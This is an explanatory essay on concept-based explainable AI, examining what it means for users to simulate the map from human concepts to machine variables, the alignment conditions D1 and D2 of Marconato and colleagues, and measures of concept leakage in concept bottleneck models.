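# Simulatability of Concept Transformations: Must Users Understand Every Change to the Variables in an Explanation?

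## What is a concept transformation, and what does it mean to simulate one?

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the decisions of trained models understandable to people. Early explanations mostly highlighted raw inputs, such as the pixels that most influenced a decision. But if a model approves a photograph of a red sports car, highlighted pixels can't show whether the car, its redness or its sportiness mattered. Many newer explanations therefore use concepts, which are properties a person can name and recognise, such as an object's size or colour. Inside a model, however, "size" is a number learned in training, and it may not behave the way a person reading the label expects.

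A concept transformation is the map from what a person means by a concept to what the machine's variable does. In *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) want this map to be simulatable, meaning that a user should be able to follow how the machine's variables change when a concept changes.

Suppose a model looks at photographs of moles and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. It multiplies a variable called "size" by 2 and refers the patient if the result exceeds 1.5. For one mole, the explanation reads "size = 0.7, weight 2", so the result is 1.4 and the model makes no referral. The doctor measures the mole at 4 millimetres and wants to know what would happen if the mole grew to 5. She can do the multiplication, but she doesn't know what 0.7 would become. The variable could be a tenth of the diameter plus 0.3, or it could be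 1.1 minus a tenth of the diameter, since both formulas give 0.7 at 4 millimetres. At 5 millimetres, the first formula gives 0.8 and the model refers the patient, while the second gives 0.6 and it does not.

### Variables, maps and interventions

A human variable is the value that a particular person assigns to a concept for a given input, here the doctor's 4 millimetres. A machine variable is a quantity inside a model, or extracted from one, that an explanation uses and names, here the 0.7. In Marconato and colleagues' account, underlying factors in the world produce an input, which the machine encodes as a list of numbers *M* and the person separately encodes as a list of concept values *H*. The person's list need not match the underlying factors. A colour-blind observer misses wavelengths that shaped the image, and most people judge an apple by its redness without knowing the biology of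 ripening. The list also differs between people. The concept "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to her patient, so a map that one user follows easily may be useless to another.

To obtain the map, fix the concept values *h*, consider all the inputs *x* that could show them, run each through the model and average:

$$p(M \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid h)}\,[\,p(M \mid x)\,]$$

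A 4-millimetre mole might give 0.69 in one photograph and 0.72 in another, and the map takes 4 millimetres to that whole spread of values. The map is therefore different from the network. A network with millions of parameters may compute the variable even when the relation between diameter and variable is a straight line, so a person can follow the map without following the network.

The doctor's question about a larger mole is about an intervention, which means setting a variable to a chosen value regardless of its usual causes. Suppose that large moles in the clinic's files are mostly dark as well. Comparing large moles with small ones would then mix up size and colour, and a variable that followed darkness could be mistaken for size. Setting the diameter to 5 millimetres without changing the colour separates the two. In the notation of causal models, this is *do*(*H* ← *h*). It cuts the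 links from the variable's causes but keeps the links to its effects, so if someone heats a piece of metal, its colour still changes with the temperature. Marconato and colleagues compare what they call name transfer to turning knobs. The person turns the "size" knob, watches the machine's numbers, and gives the name "size" to the one that changes.

Some models are built from the start to use named concepts as their variables. In a concept bottleneck model, described by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a network *g* turns the input into a list of concept values and a second part *f* turns that list into the decision, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). They trained such models on 36,369 knee x-rays to grade arthritis using ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The x-ray affects the grade only through those ten numbers.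 If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur, they can overwrite the number and get a new prediction. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still describes this use as standard.

This overwriting is also called intervention, and is easy to confuse with the doctor's intervention. Koh and colleagues stress that they change the concept's value inside the model, not the actual bone spur, whereas the doctor changes the mole and asks about the number.

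Other explanations start from a model that wasn't trained to use concepts, and a separate tool, called a concept-based explainer, extracts them afterwards. One such tool, TCAV, fits linear classifiers to the model's internal activations using labelled examples of each concept. Others split the activations into components without labels, so the components have to be named later. For comparison, Koh and colleagues tried something similar, using simple linear probes to read the clinical concepts off an ordinary network. The average error on the x-ray concepts was 0.68, against about 0.53 in the bottleneck models. Because this error is an average over test cases, it doesn't show how a variable's value changes when one concept changes and the others stay the same. The doctor needs to know that whether the variable was trained into the model or extracted afterwards.

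### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Marconato and colleagues take the word "simulatable" from Zachary Lipton. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) objected that researchers kept calling models interpretable without defining the term, and he distinguished three kinds of transparency.

Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if "a person can contemplate the entire model at once". Lipton takes this to mean that a person could use the input and the parameters to step through every calculation in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks human cognition is limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. A large decision tree may need only a short path from root to leaf for any single case, so there may be two versions of the test, one based on the size of the model and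 the other on the computation needed for each prediction. No family of models is always simulatable. A linear model with enough inputs, for example, can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

Decomposability requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might stand for all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Each input must therefore be interpretable on its own, which Lipton notes disqualifies some models with highly engineered or anonymous features. Lipton also warns against trusting the intuitive explanations too far, since the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age or infancy.

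Algorithmic transparency concerns training and does not affect what a variable means. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but there was no such guarantee for deep learning.

Lipton's simulatability test is whether a person can work out a model's output from its inputs, which are taken as given. Marconato and colleagues ask about the map that gives the model's variables their meaning. The mole rule passes Lipton's test whatever its "size" variable means, because applying the rule takes only one multiplication and one comparison. Suppose the variable scrambles diameters, so that 4 millimetres gives 0.7, 5 gives 0.2 and 6 gives 0.9. The doctor can still do the arithmetic but can't tell how a larger mole would change the result.

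The reverse failure is also possible. The knee x-ray model feeds its ten concepts into a small three-layer neural network, which no radiologist will step through during a consultation. A radiologist can still follow the map if the model's bone-spur number rises and falls with her own grade.

Decomposability is closer to the new requirement, because it also concerns what the inputs mean. But a plain-language description of each input, such as "size", is enough for decomposability. The new requirement applies the standard Lipton set for whole models to the meaning of the inputs.

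Not everyone separates simulatability from decomposability. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, arrange the three kinds as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable, and they want the variables of a simulatable linear model to be readable. Lipton does not nest them. He treats it as one failure when a linear model loses simulatability because it has too many inputs, and as a separate failure when it loses decomposability because its inputs are heavily engineered. Under the nested scheme, the mole rule with a scrambled "size" would not count as simulatable, and there would be no name for a calculation that anyone can do on numbers that mean nothing to them.

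*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case in practice. Child-welfare screeners saw a risk score from 1 to 20 together with the contribution of individual features. The model was a linear regression, one of the simplest types, on more than 400 hand-made features. Most of the screeners' confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation. One expert could not see why missing birth dates for both parents should lower the risk. This evidence fits the case only partly, because much of the trouble was that features were awkwardly worded or their relevance was unclear, and a model with 400 inputs would also have difficulty passing Lipton's test.

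Zytek and colleagues call a feature simulatable if the user has enough information and knowledge to recompute it from the raw data. "Test grade over time" is not simulatable, although everyone understands the words, because it could be the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average. They also hold that rescaled features are almost never interpretable and that explanations should normally show the original units. The doctor would then see "4 millimetres" instead of "0.7". This solves the problem when someone knows the formula to undo, but a variable learned by a network usually comes without one.

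### Working out and anticipating

Lipton uses "simulate" to mean carrying out the steps oneself. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, by whatever means. They use two tests. In forward simulation, the person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered input. Both senses are still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes simulation as a human inspecting the entire model and calculating its output, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) bases it on how well a person given the explanations can predict the outputs.

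To simulate a map in the first sense, the doctor works out its value by putting 5 millimetres into the formula and getting 0.8. In the second sense, she anticipates the value. After looking at forty moles with their numbers, she expects roughly 0.8 for this one, though she may never have seen a formula. Her question about the growing mole is a counterfactual simulation in which she predicts the machine variable instead of the output.

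A person can have either ability without the other. Someone can work through a formula with a logarithm and two exponents on paper in a minute and may still have no feel for what it will produce. There is also reason to doubt Hase and Bansal's view that successful prediction is a sign that a person understands why the model produces its outputs. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models stand in for human users. The stand-ins had only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanation, no example of the model's behaviour and no access to its variables. They still matched the model's predictions more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The test cases were balanced so that always giving the correct label would score 50%, so the stand-ins also reproduced a good share of the model's mistakes. The result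 does not carry over directly to people and maps, because these were machines predicting final outputs, but it does show that a good prediction does not establish that the predictor understands the mechanism.

A map can also be followed in two directions. The doctor goes from concept to variable when she anticipates how 0.7 will change if the mole grows. She goes from variable to concept when she reads an explanation and works out how large a mole 0.7 represents. One direction can be harder than the other. If a variable stores the square root of the diameter, reading a 2 as 4 millimetres takes one multiplication, while anticipating the value for 5 millimetres takes a square root. If the variable has only three levels, anticipating is trivial, but she can't recover the diameter from the middle level because it could stand for anything from 3 to 6 millimetres.

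Name transfer covers only the direction from concept to variable, since the person changes a concept and observes the variable. Someone who later receives a finished explanation usually has to infer the concept from the variable. For variables that come in groups, Marconato and colleagues' formal conditions cover both directions by requiring a map that the user can simulate and that is also invertible on average.

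### The requirement, and how it differs from faithfulness

Marconato and colleagues say that in their most general case, where concepts may influence one another, a simulatable transformation means "users can understand changes happening to all of the variables involved". They consider this enough for name transfer, provided not too many factors change at once. Elsewhere they say users can anticipate the change, or grasp the general mechanism behind the transformation. These three demands differ, because users could anticipate a change without knowing its mechanism, and could grasp the general mechanism without being able to compute each value. The reference to Lipton suggests a strict reading, in which users step through the calculation, but the wording mostly supports anticipation.

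Marconato and colleagues concede that one cannot tell in advance which transformations are simulatable, because that depends on the user's knowledge and cognitive limits. They also wrote in the preprint that user studies can assess simulatability in practice, but that sentence is not in the published version.

An explanation can be false even when the user fully understands the map from her concepts to its variables. Concept alignment, Marconato and colleagues' name for the relation they want between human and machine variables, is a property of that map. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes, whether or not anyone understands it, and is a property of the map from the model's internal state to the same variables. Suppose an explainer's "size" follows the diameter of the mole exactly, but the model refers patients based on colour. The doctor understands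 the variable perfectly but learns something false about the model. The scrambled "size" does drive every referral, so that explanation is faithful, but she cannot use it.

The terminology is unsettled here too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness, in which a person or a language model must predict the output from the explanation. Poché and colleagues instead treat faithfulness as an internal property of the explanation and simulatability as its usefulness to whoever receives it. Both papers are discussing the prediction of outputs. The two properties are easier to separate for the map from concepts to variables, because they belong to different maps and either can be repaired without changing the other. A concept bottleneck model is faithful to some extent by design, since it predicts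 from the same variables that appear in its explanation, but its "size" variable can be as scrambled as any other model's.

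## Is it enough that each machine variable follows one human concept?

The knob picture of name transfer requires a panel with one knob for each concept and a display of the machine's variables, which nobody has in practice. When a model has learned its variables without labels, researchers instead collect or construct inputs whose concept values they know, feed them to the model and look for variables that match. When the training data include concept labels, those labels provide the names, but Marconato and colleagues still want the user to be able to find the match herself.

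The task is easiest if each variable follows exactly one concept. Research on "disentangled" representations has long aimed at this, partly in the hope of making models interpretable. Marconato and colleagues argue that it isn't enough, because a variable can depend on size alone and still change with size in a way that nobody can follow.

### Two conditions for transferring a name

Their Definition 6 sets out what the map must look like. Let $G_1, \dots, G_n$ be the underlying factors that produce the input. For a photograph of a mole, these might be the diameter, the colour and the lighting in the room. Marconato and colleagues first suppose that the user directly understands some of the factors, say diameter and colour, and they write $\mathcal{I}$ for this group. (The definition works equally well with the person's own concept values in place of the factors.) The group $\mathcal{J}$ contains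 the machine variables that appear in the explanation. Concept alignment requires each of these variables to have the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big), \qquad j \in \mathcal{J}.$$

Here $\pi(j)$ is the index of the one factor that variable $j$ follows, $\mu_j$ is the rule that turns the factor's value into the variable's value, and $N_j$ is random noise unrelated to any factor.

Condition D1 forbids mixing, so as long as $G_{\pi(j)}$ keeps its value, $M_j$ must stay the same even if someone forcibly changes all the other factors, including those the user doesn't understand. D1 also requires $\pi$ to be surjective, so every factor in $\mathcal{I}$ has at least one variable following it. Two variables may follow the same factor, such as when one stores the diameter in millimetres and the other in inches, because the user can trace both back to the same concept.

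Condition D2 requires $\mu_j$ to be monotonic in expectation. After averaging over the noise, the variable must either rise every time the factor rises or fall every time:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_j(g', N_j)] > \mathbb{E}[\mu_j(g, N_j)]\ \text{ for all } g' > g, \quad \text{or the same with } < \text{ throughout.}$$

Both formulas the doctor considered for her "size" variable meet this condition, since one rises by 0.1 per millimetre and the other falls by 0.1. She can find out which one she has by turning the knob once, and D2 guarantees that the direction will never change. The scrambled variable, which went from 0.7 to 0.2 to 0.9 as the mole grew, satisfies D1 but fails D2.

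D2 only requires the variable to rise in expectation, so it can still fall from one photograph to another when the mole is larger. Suppose the average value is 0.70 for 4-millimetre moles and 0.71 for 5-millimetre moles, and individual photographs scatter around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. D2 holds, but if the doctor compares one photograph of each size, the larger mole will have the lower value about 47% of the time.

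Proposition 1 connects D1 to disentanglement, which Marconato and colleagues define with a test. Fix the diameter at 4 millimetres, let everything else vary as it usually does, and record the spread of values that the variable takes. Then fix the diameter at 4 again but force the other factors to chosen values, such as a black mole in dim light, and record the spread again. The distance $d$ between the two spreads is zero if the other factors make no difference. Taking the worst choice of the other factors, and averaging over the values $g_i$ of the fixed one, gives a score for each pair of factor and variable. A representation is disentangled if every variable has some factor for which the score is zero:

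$$\max_j \min_i\ \mathbb{E}_{g_i}\Big[\max_{g_{-i}}\, d\big(p(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)),\ p(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i,\, G_{-i} \leftarrow g_{-i}))\big)\Big] = 0$$

According to Proposition 1, D1 holds if and only if the representation is disentangled. If a variable depends on the diameter alone, fixing the diameter fixes its spread, and changing the other factors cannot affect it. If a variable depends on both diameter and colour, fixing either one still lets the other change it, so no factor gives a score of zero.

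This proof deals only with mixing. If a machine's single variable follows only the diameter, the machine would pass the test even if the user also cares about colour. D1 would fail, because $\pi$ is not surjective. Strictly speaking, disentanglement is therefore equivalent to the ban on mixing, and covering every concept is an additional requirement.

### Three machines that follow size and nothing else

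Suppose that size has five equally common levels, and that three machines each store it in one variable.

| Size level | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.69 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.10 | 50 |
| 4 | 40 | 1.39 | 20 |
| 5 | 50 | 1.61 | 40 |

Machine A multiplies the level by ten, machine B takes its natural logarithm, and machine C uses A's numbers in a scrambled order. Each machine gives every level a different number, so each keeps the full information about size, $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. Each variable depends on size alone, so D1 holds for each. No measure of information or test for disentanglement would distinguish the machines.

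Even with machine C, the user can find out which variable to call "size", because it changes when she turns the size knob and not when she turns any other. But she will struggle to use the name to predict or interpret the variable's values. As size goes up one level at a time, the value falls by 20, rises by 40, falls by 30 and rises by 20, so she cannot use one change to predict the next. If she has seen that levels 1 and 5 give 30 and 40, she will expect level 3 to give a value between them, but it gives 50. And if an explanation reads "size = 20" on a scale from 10 to 50, she will picture something small, although 20 is the value for the second-largest level.

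Marconato and colleagues describe two worse cases, both of which D1 permits. A rule may give several levels the same number, so the user can't tell them apart, or it may shuffle a continuous range arbitrarily, so she has no finite table to learn.

Five levels can go in 5! = 120 orders, and only two of these are monotonic, one rising and one falling. With ten levels, it is two out of 3,628,800. A monotonic order therefore has to come from something other than D1. Trained models don't necessarily fail D2 this often, since their orders aren't random and networks tend to give similar inputs similar values.

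D2 fixes the direction of a change but not its amount. Under machine B, going from level 1 to level 2 adds 0.69, while going from level 4 to level 5 adds only 0.22. The doctor needs to know the amount because her model refers the patient when "size" exceeds 0.75, and D2 allows an extra millimetre to take the variable from 0.70 to either 0.74 or 0.80. She can still use D2 to reason from one case to another. If the variable rises with diameter and a 6-millimetre mole led to a referral, then apart from noise a 7-millimetre mole will too.

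### How many examples does it take to match the variables?

Marconato and colleagues also argue that alignment reduces the number of examples a user has to supply to tools that extract concepts from a finished model. These tools use examples with known concept values to work out which internal states go with which concepts. Suppose there are *n* yes-or-no concepts that can change independently. If the model's internal code is invertible, so it loses no information, but is not aligned, matching the code to the concepts may take up to $2^n$ examples. If the code is aligned, about *n* are enough, because changing each concept once shows which variable follows it. For ten concepts, an unaligned code may need up to 1,024 examples, while an aligned code needs about 10.

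The number is large because it counts combinations of concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and an arbitrary invertible code can assign each one an internal state with no pattern. Knowing the state for "large, dark, round" then doesn't help the user predict the state for "large, dark, oval", so the user has to look up nearly every combination separately.

But this is the worst case, and codes that mix concepts can be much easier. Suppose the first variable records whether the mole is large, and the second records whether the answers to "large?" and "dark?" differ. The second variable mixes two concepts, which violates D1. Someone who knows that the whole code consists of comparisons like this can work it out for ten concepts from 11 examples, by starting from one case and changing each concept once. So the difficulty comes from the lack of a known pattern, which misalignment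 alone doesn't imply.

The argument also supports only D1. A yes-or-no concept has two levels, and any rule that gives them different values is monotonic, so D2 adds no further requirement. Suppose instead that there are ten concepts with five levels each. If every variable follows one concept but scrambles it like machine C, someone who changes one concept at a time can write down all ten tables from 41 examples, because they need one starting case plus four changes for each concept. An arbitrary code that mixes the concepts could need $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, examples. Scrambling therefore takes few examples to discover. It is also easy to undo, since a program could use the tables to convert each value back into a size level before showing it to anyone, but a user without such a program has to remember the tables.

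### Is monotonicity the right place to draw the line?

D2 compares values with "greater than", so it applies only to concepts whose values have an order. Blood groups have no order, so a machine that codes A, B, AB and O as 1, 2, 3 and 4 is neither monotonic nor non-monotonic until someone chooses an order for the groups, and then the answer depends on that choice. For categories spread over several variables, Marconato and colleagues use a separate definition for groups of variables, which requires the map to be "simulatable" instead of "monotonic".

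Some maps that fail D2 are also familiar. On a twelve-hour clock, the number rises to 12 and then drops to 1, and hardly anyone finds this confusing. A compass bearing jumps from 359 degrees to 0. A medical variable might store how far a patient's temperature is from 37 °C, so it falls from 1 to 0 as the temperature rises from 36 to 37, then climbs again. A nurse could immediately anticipate each of those changes, although she couldn't work out the temperature from the variable, since a value of 1 could mean 36 or 38.

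There are also maps that satisfy D2 but are hard to follow. If five levels of size map to the values 10, 11, 48, 49 and 500, the user always knows whether the value will rise or fall when the size changes, but almost never by how much.

So monotonicity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a person to anticipate a change in full. Marconato and colleagues call it only a conservative guarantee that a person could transfer the name. They note that it covers maps that obviously preserve meaning, such as a change of units, and many curved maps. An application may add further restrictions. They give no experiment with people to support this choice, so D2 is best read as a convenient stand-in for simulatability in the simplest case, where each concept is a quantity and each variable follows one concept. D2 does exclude machine C, as they need it to.

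### When the cause of a change has no name

D1 also excludes influences that the explanation never mentions, which are harder to catch than a mixture of two named concepts. A user who turns every knob on the panel will find out that "size" also responds to colour. But if "size" responds to the type of camera and the panel has no knob for that, she will see the number change and be unable to find out why. This is concept leakage, in which a machine variable carries information about something other than the concept it is named after.

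Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of white shapes on a black background. Researchers train a model to report the shape and its size, using full labels for both, and then freeze it. Next they ask whether a predictor can tell from those two variables alone if the shape is nearer the top right or bottom left corner. Shape and size are unrelated to position, so the predictor should do no better than guessing. In practice it can do better, which means that the variables called "shape" and "size" also carry information about position. The same can happen with colours. If a variable called "red" also switches on for a few blue objects, the explanation given for accepting a blue object may be that it was red.

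Their Definition 7 measures leakage by how much the named variables help in predicting a label *Y* that depends only on the hidden factors:

$$\Lambda = \max_\lambda \mathbb{E}\big[\log q_\lambda(Y \mid X)\big] - \max_\gamma \mathbb{E}\big[\log r_\gamma(Y)\big]$$

The predictor $q_\lambda$ has access to the input *X* only through the machine's named variables. The predictor $r_\gamma$ gets no input and can only learn how common each label is. The formula takes the best version of each and subtracts the average log-likelihood of $r_\gamma$ from that of $q_\lambda$. This score is higher when a predictor gives the correct answer a higher probability. Suppose that half the shapes lie near each corner. With logarithms to base 2, $r_\gamma$ scores −1. If $q_\lambda$ is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 80%, it scores −0.72, so the leakage is 0.28 bits.

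The researchers must set the position by intervention for this measurement. In a collection where hearts mostly sat in the top right corner, even a shape variable with no leakage would predict the corner fairly well.

Proposition 2 puts bounds on the result. Write $G_{-\mathcal{I}}$ for the hidden factors, $M_{\mathcal{J}}$ for the named variables and $I(A, B)$ for mutual information, which is the number of bits that knowing *A* reveals about *B*. Then

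$$I(M_{\mathcal{J}}, Y) \le \Lambda \le I(G_{-\mathcal{I}}, Y).$$

Leakage is at least what the named variables reveal about the label, and at most what the hidden factors reveal about it. In the corners example, the upper bound is 1 bit because the position determines the label. If the machine gives a single value for each input, leakage equals the lower bound.

Marconato and colleagues then prove that variables which encode nothing about the hidden factors have zero leakage (Proposition 3), and aligned variables meet that condition by D1. They apply the result to a model with two variables, named "tail" and "fur". Cats and dogs have both features, so these variables should not distinguish the species. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez had attributed leakage in such cases to storing yes-or-no concepts as continuous numbers. For example, "fur" values of 0.90 for cats and 0.95 for dogs both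 mean "has fur", but the difference reveals the species. Marconato and colleagues instead attribute the leakage to a failure to separate relevant from irrelevant factors, since a variable that followed only fur would have the same value for both animals.

The two accounts are more compatible than this suggests. Continuous numbers give a model room for extra information, and D1 is violated when training puts information there. Using yes-or-no variables instead doesn't always prevent leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which such variables also leaked, though less. They could leak through their mistakes, for instance if a fur detector misses more cats than dogs.

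### An inequality that points the wrong way

Marconato and colleagues also claim the converse, that leakage can be zero only if the named variables contain no information about the hidden factors. This would make a leakage score of zero a certificate of cleanliness. The claim rests on the data-processing inequality, a theorem by which processing a signal can never add information about where it came from. From it they derive

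$$I(M_{\mathcal{J}}, Y) \ge I(M_{\mathcal{J}}, G_{-\mathcal{I}}).$$

The inequality sign should be reversed. The label depends only on the hidden factors, so the named variables cannot carry more information about the label than about those factors. The correct statement is $I(M_{\mathcal{J}}, Y) \le I(M_{\mathcal{J}}, G_{-\mathcal{I}})$, which allows the variables to carry no information about the label but a great deal about the hidden factors. The error appears in both the September 2023 preprint and the version published that November.

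Measured leakage can be zero even when a machine variable carries information about the hidden factors. Suppose the hidden factors are two independent fair coin tosses, the label is the first toss, and the machine variable copies the second. Knowing the second toss doesn't help predict the first, so $\Lambda = 0$, yet the variable carries one bit about the hidden factors. In the clinic, the first toss might be whether the patient has a family history of skin cancer, and the second which of two cameras took the picture. If the label is family history and "size" actually records the camera, measured leakage is zero, but the doctor sees "size" change whenever a colleague uses the other camera.

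Proposition 3 still holds, and aligned variables still do not leak. The converse also holds if we require zero leakage for every label that one could compute from the hidden factors. The variables then contain no information about those factors, because the second coin is itself one of those labels. But testing every label requires knowing what the hidden factors are. If we test only one label, a positive score proves that something has leaked, but a score of zero is only weak evidence that nothing has.

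### Measuring leakage in working models

Definition 7 assumes that the named concepts are irrelevant to the label. Most models have it the other way round, and use tumour grade because tumour grade matters for the treatment. A practical score then has to subtract whatever the true concept would legitimately reveal. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, do this with their concepts-task leakage score,

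$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{1}{H(Y)}\,\max\big\{I(M_i, Y) - I(C_i, Y),\ 0\big\},$$

where $M_i$ is the machine's variable for concept *i*, $C_i$ is the concept's true value, *Y* is the label and $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty about the label in bits. If the label carries 1 bit, the true tumour grade reveals 0.3 of it and the variable called "tumour grade" reveals 0.5, then the score is 0.2. A companion score does the same for pairs of concepts, and measures how much more the machine's variables reveal about each other than the true concepts do.

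Parisini and colleagues describe how the extra 0.2 could arise. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no biopsy concept records. Training rewards correct recommendations, so the model may learn to store signs of spread in its "tumour grade" variable. A doctor who then corrects a wrong grade also erases that information without knowing it was there, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade.

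You can't detect this from ordinary accuracy scores. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on one set of computer-drawn scenes, and both scored 100% on the concepts and 100% on the label. They then replaced every concept variable with its true value. One model did as well as a classifier trained on the true values, and the other scored 67 percentage points lower. Across eight data settings, the correlation between the leakage score and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was lowest for photographs of skin lesions, the data most like the doctor's moles, where the leakage score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. An older score did worse on these photographs, with a correlation of −0.06.

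A score that subtracts one amount of information from another can also miss a variable that follows the wrong concept. Suppose that grade and spread are independent, each with two equally likely values, and that the label has four classes, one for each combination. A variable called "grade" that copies spread instead reveals 1 bit about the label. The true grade would also reveal 1 bit, so the concepts-task score is zero. Makonnen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring $I(Y; M \mid C)$, the information that the machine's variables add about the label for someone who already knows the true concepts. In this example, it is 1 bit. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the machine's variables, then compare their errors. On artificial data with a known amount of leakage, the estimates fell as leakage fell in nearly every set-up.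 A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true value.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes a similar approach, with one simple linear classifier trained on the true concepts and another on the machine's. In one of its examples, a model identifies men partly by storing the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The concepts-task score had become fairly standard by late 2026. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) and *CBM-Bench* (2026) both use it, and CBM-Bench adds a "purity" score that measures whether each true concept has one clear match among the machine's variables.

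All of these measures would miss the camera. They compare the machine's variables with the label or with the other named concepts, and the camera is neither. A criterion from Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, would catch it. They point out that training a variable to predict a concept ensures that it contains the concept, and does nothing to keep other things out. In the worst case the variable could encode the entire input and still predict the concept perfectly. They therefore require

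$$I(Z_j;\, X \mid C_j) = 0,$$

which means that once someone knows the true value of concept $C_j$, the variable $Z_j$ tells them nothing more about the input *X*. No label appears in the formula. If "size" records the camera and the camera leaves traces in the photograph, the left-hand side is 1 bit instead of zero.

The criterion is strict, and its strictness depends on the labels. If the annotators recorded only "large" or "small" but the variable follows the exact diameter, the variable contains more information about the photograph than the label does, and this extra information violates the criterion. Yet the doctor would probably be glad to have the diameter. The variable follows the right concept in finer detail, and both D1 and D2 hold if we treat diameter as the concept.

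A low score can also come from a model that doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, using one training run of each. A standard concept bottleneck model has a concepts-task score of 0.052, and a probabilistic version has the highest, 0.108. An energy-based version scores 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept variables stay clean because the decision doesn't depend on them. An explanation built from them would be easy to understand but would misdescribe the model.

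Another way to look for leakage is to alter the concepts and measure how accuracy changes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* does this with two tests. The first shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the image, and retrains the model. If the model still predicts well, it must be using information that bypasses the concepts. The second supplies the true value of every concept. Accuracy should then fall if the model relies on anything beyond the named concepts, and otherwise stay the same or improve. A model that had learned its concepts without human labels leaked strongly, because its final layer could infer the class from the exact size of the concept activations. The paper's proposed model showed no sign of leakage.

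### Can leakage be harmless?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary, although most of this research treats it as a defect. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, and a model that has to recognise reptiles will do badly if it can use only the listed concepts and scales are not among them. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the machine's variables contain the information about the label that the listed concepts lack, and if the information about each listed concept is in an identifiable part of those variables that a user can overwrite without destroying the rest.

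The main demonstration is a model that identifies bird species from 22 named variables and 500 unnamed ones. Its training includes a penalty for wrong answers when it receives the true concept values. It identifies 73% of birds correctly, compared with 48% for a model restricted to the 22 concepts, and it predicts the concepts themselves almost as well. It also responds better to corrections. On average, the two models share 4.3 of the five largest final-layer weights for each species, about as many as two training runs of the restricted model share. Without the penalty, they share 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model looks no less interpretable on the field's usual measures, and that the claim that it is less interpretable is unfalsifiable without a stated definition of interpretability.

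Concept alignment is such a definition, and none of these measurements tests it. They show how well the variables predict the concepts, how the output responds when someone overwrites a variable, and which variables carry the most weight, but not how a named variable responds when one thing in the picture changes and everything else stays the same. The bird model might do well on a test of that too. It has 500 separate variables for extra information, so less of that information has to go into the 22 named ones, and a user might be able to follow all 22.

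She still couldn't anticipate the decision, because the unnamed variables also feed into it and any change to the bird may alter them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. That seems wrong for the restricted model. Its predictions depend only on its 22 concept values, so those values and the weights fully account for each prediction, including the mistakes. They can't account for the bird's actual species, and the restriction lowered accuracy by about 26 percentage points.

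## What must users understand when several variables change together?

The rule of one concept per variable also rules out codes that people can read easily. Suppose a model sorts moles into small, medium and large, with one yes-or-no variable for each category. This is called a one-hot encoding, and programmers often use it for unordered categories such as blood groups. As a mole grows, the variable for "medium" goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. Because this change isn't monotonic, the code fails D2, even though anyone can anticipate the change.

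The variables for a position can fail D1 instead. Suppose the doctor's model also records where the mole lies in the photograph. The mole's horizontal and vertical distances from the centre are two concepts, since a mole can move sideways without moving up. But the model may store polar coordinates, which are the straight-line distance from the centre and the angle. Moving the mole sideways or up then usually changes both variables, and D1 forbids this mixing. Marconato and colleagues give one-hot codes and polar coordinates as cases where mixing need not harm interpretability.

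Such cases may be common in trained models. Sparse autoencoders, the most widely used tool for splitting a network's activations into concepts, give each concept a single direction and therefore a single number. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead groups directions into blocks and represents each input with a few whole blocks. On activations from the image model DINOv3, the blocks gave a more compact description than single directions, and the concepts typically filled two to four dimensions. In one block for rabbit faces, the nose and the eyes occupy different regions.

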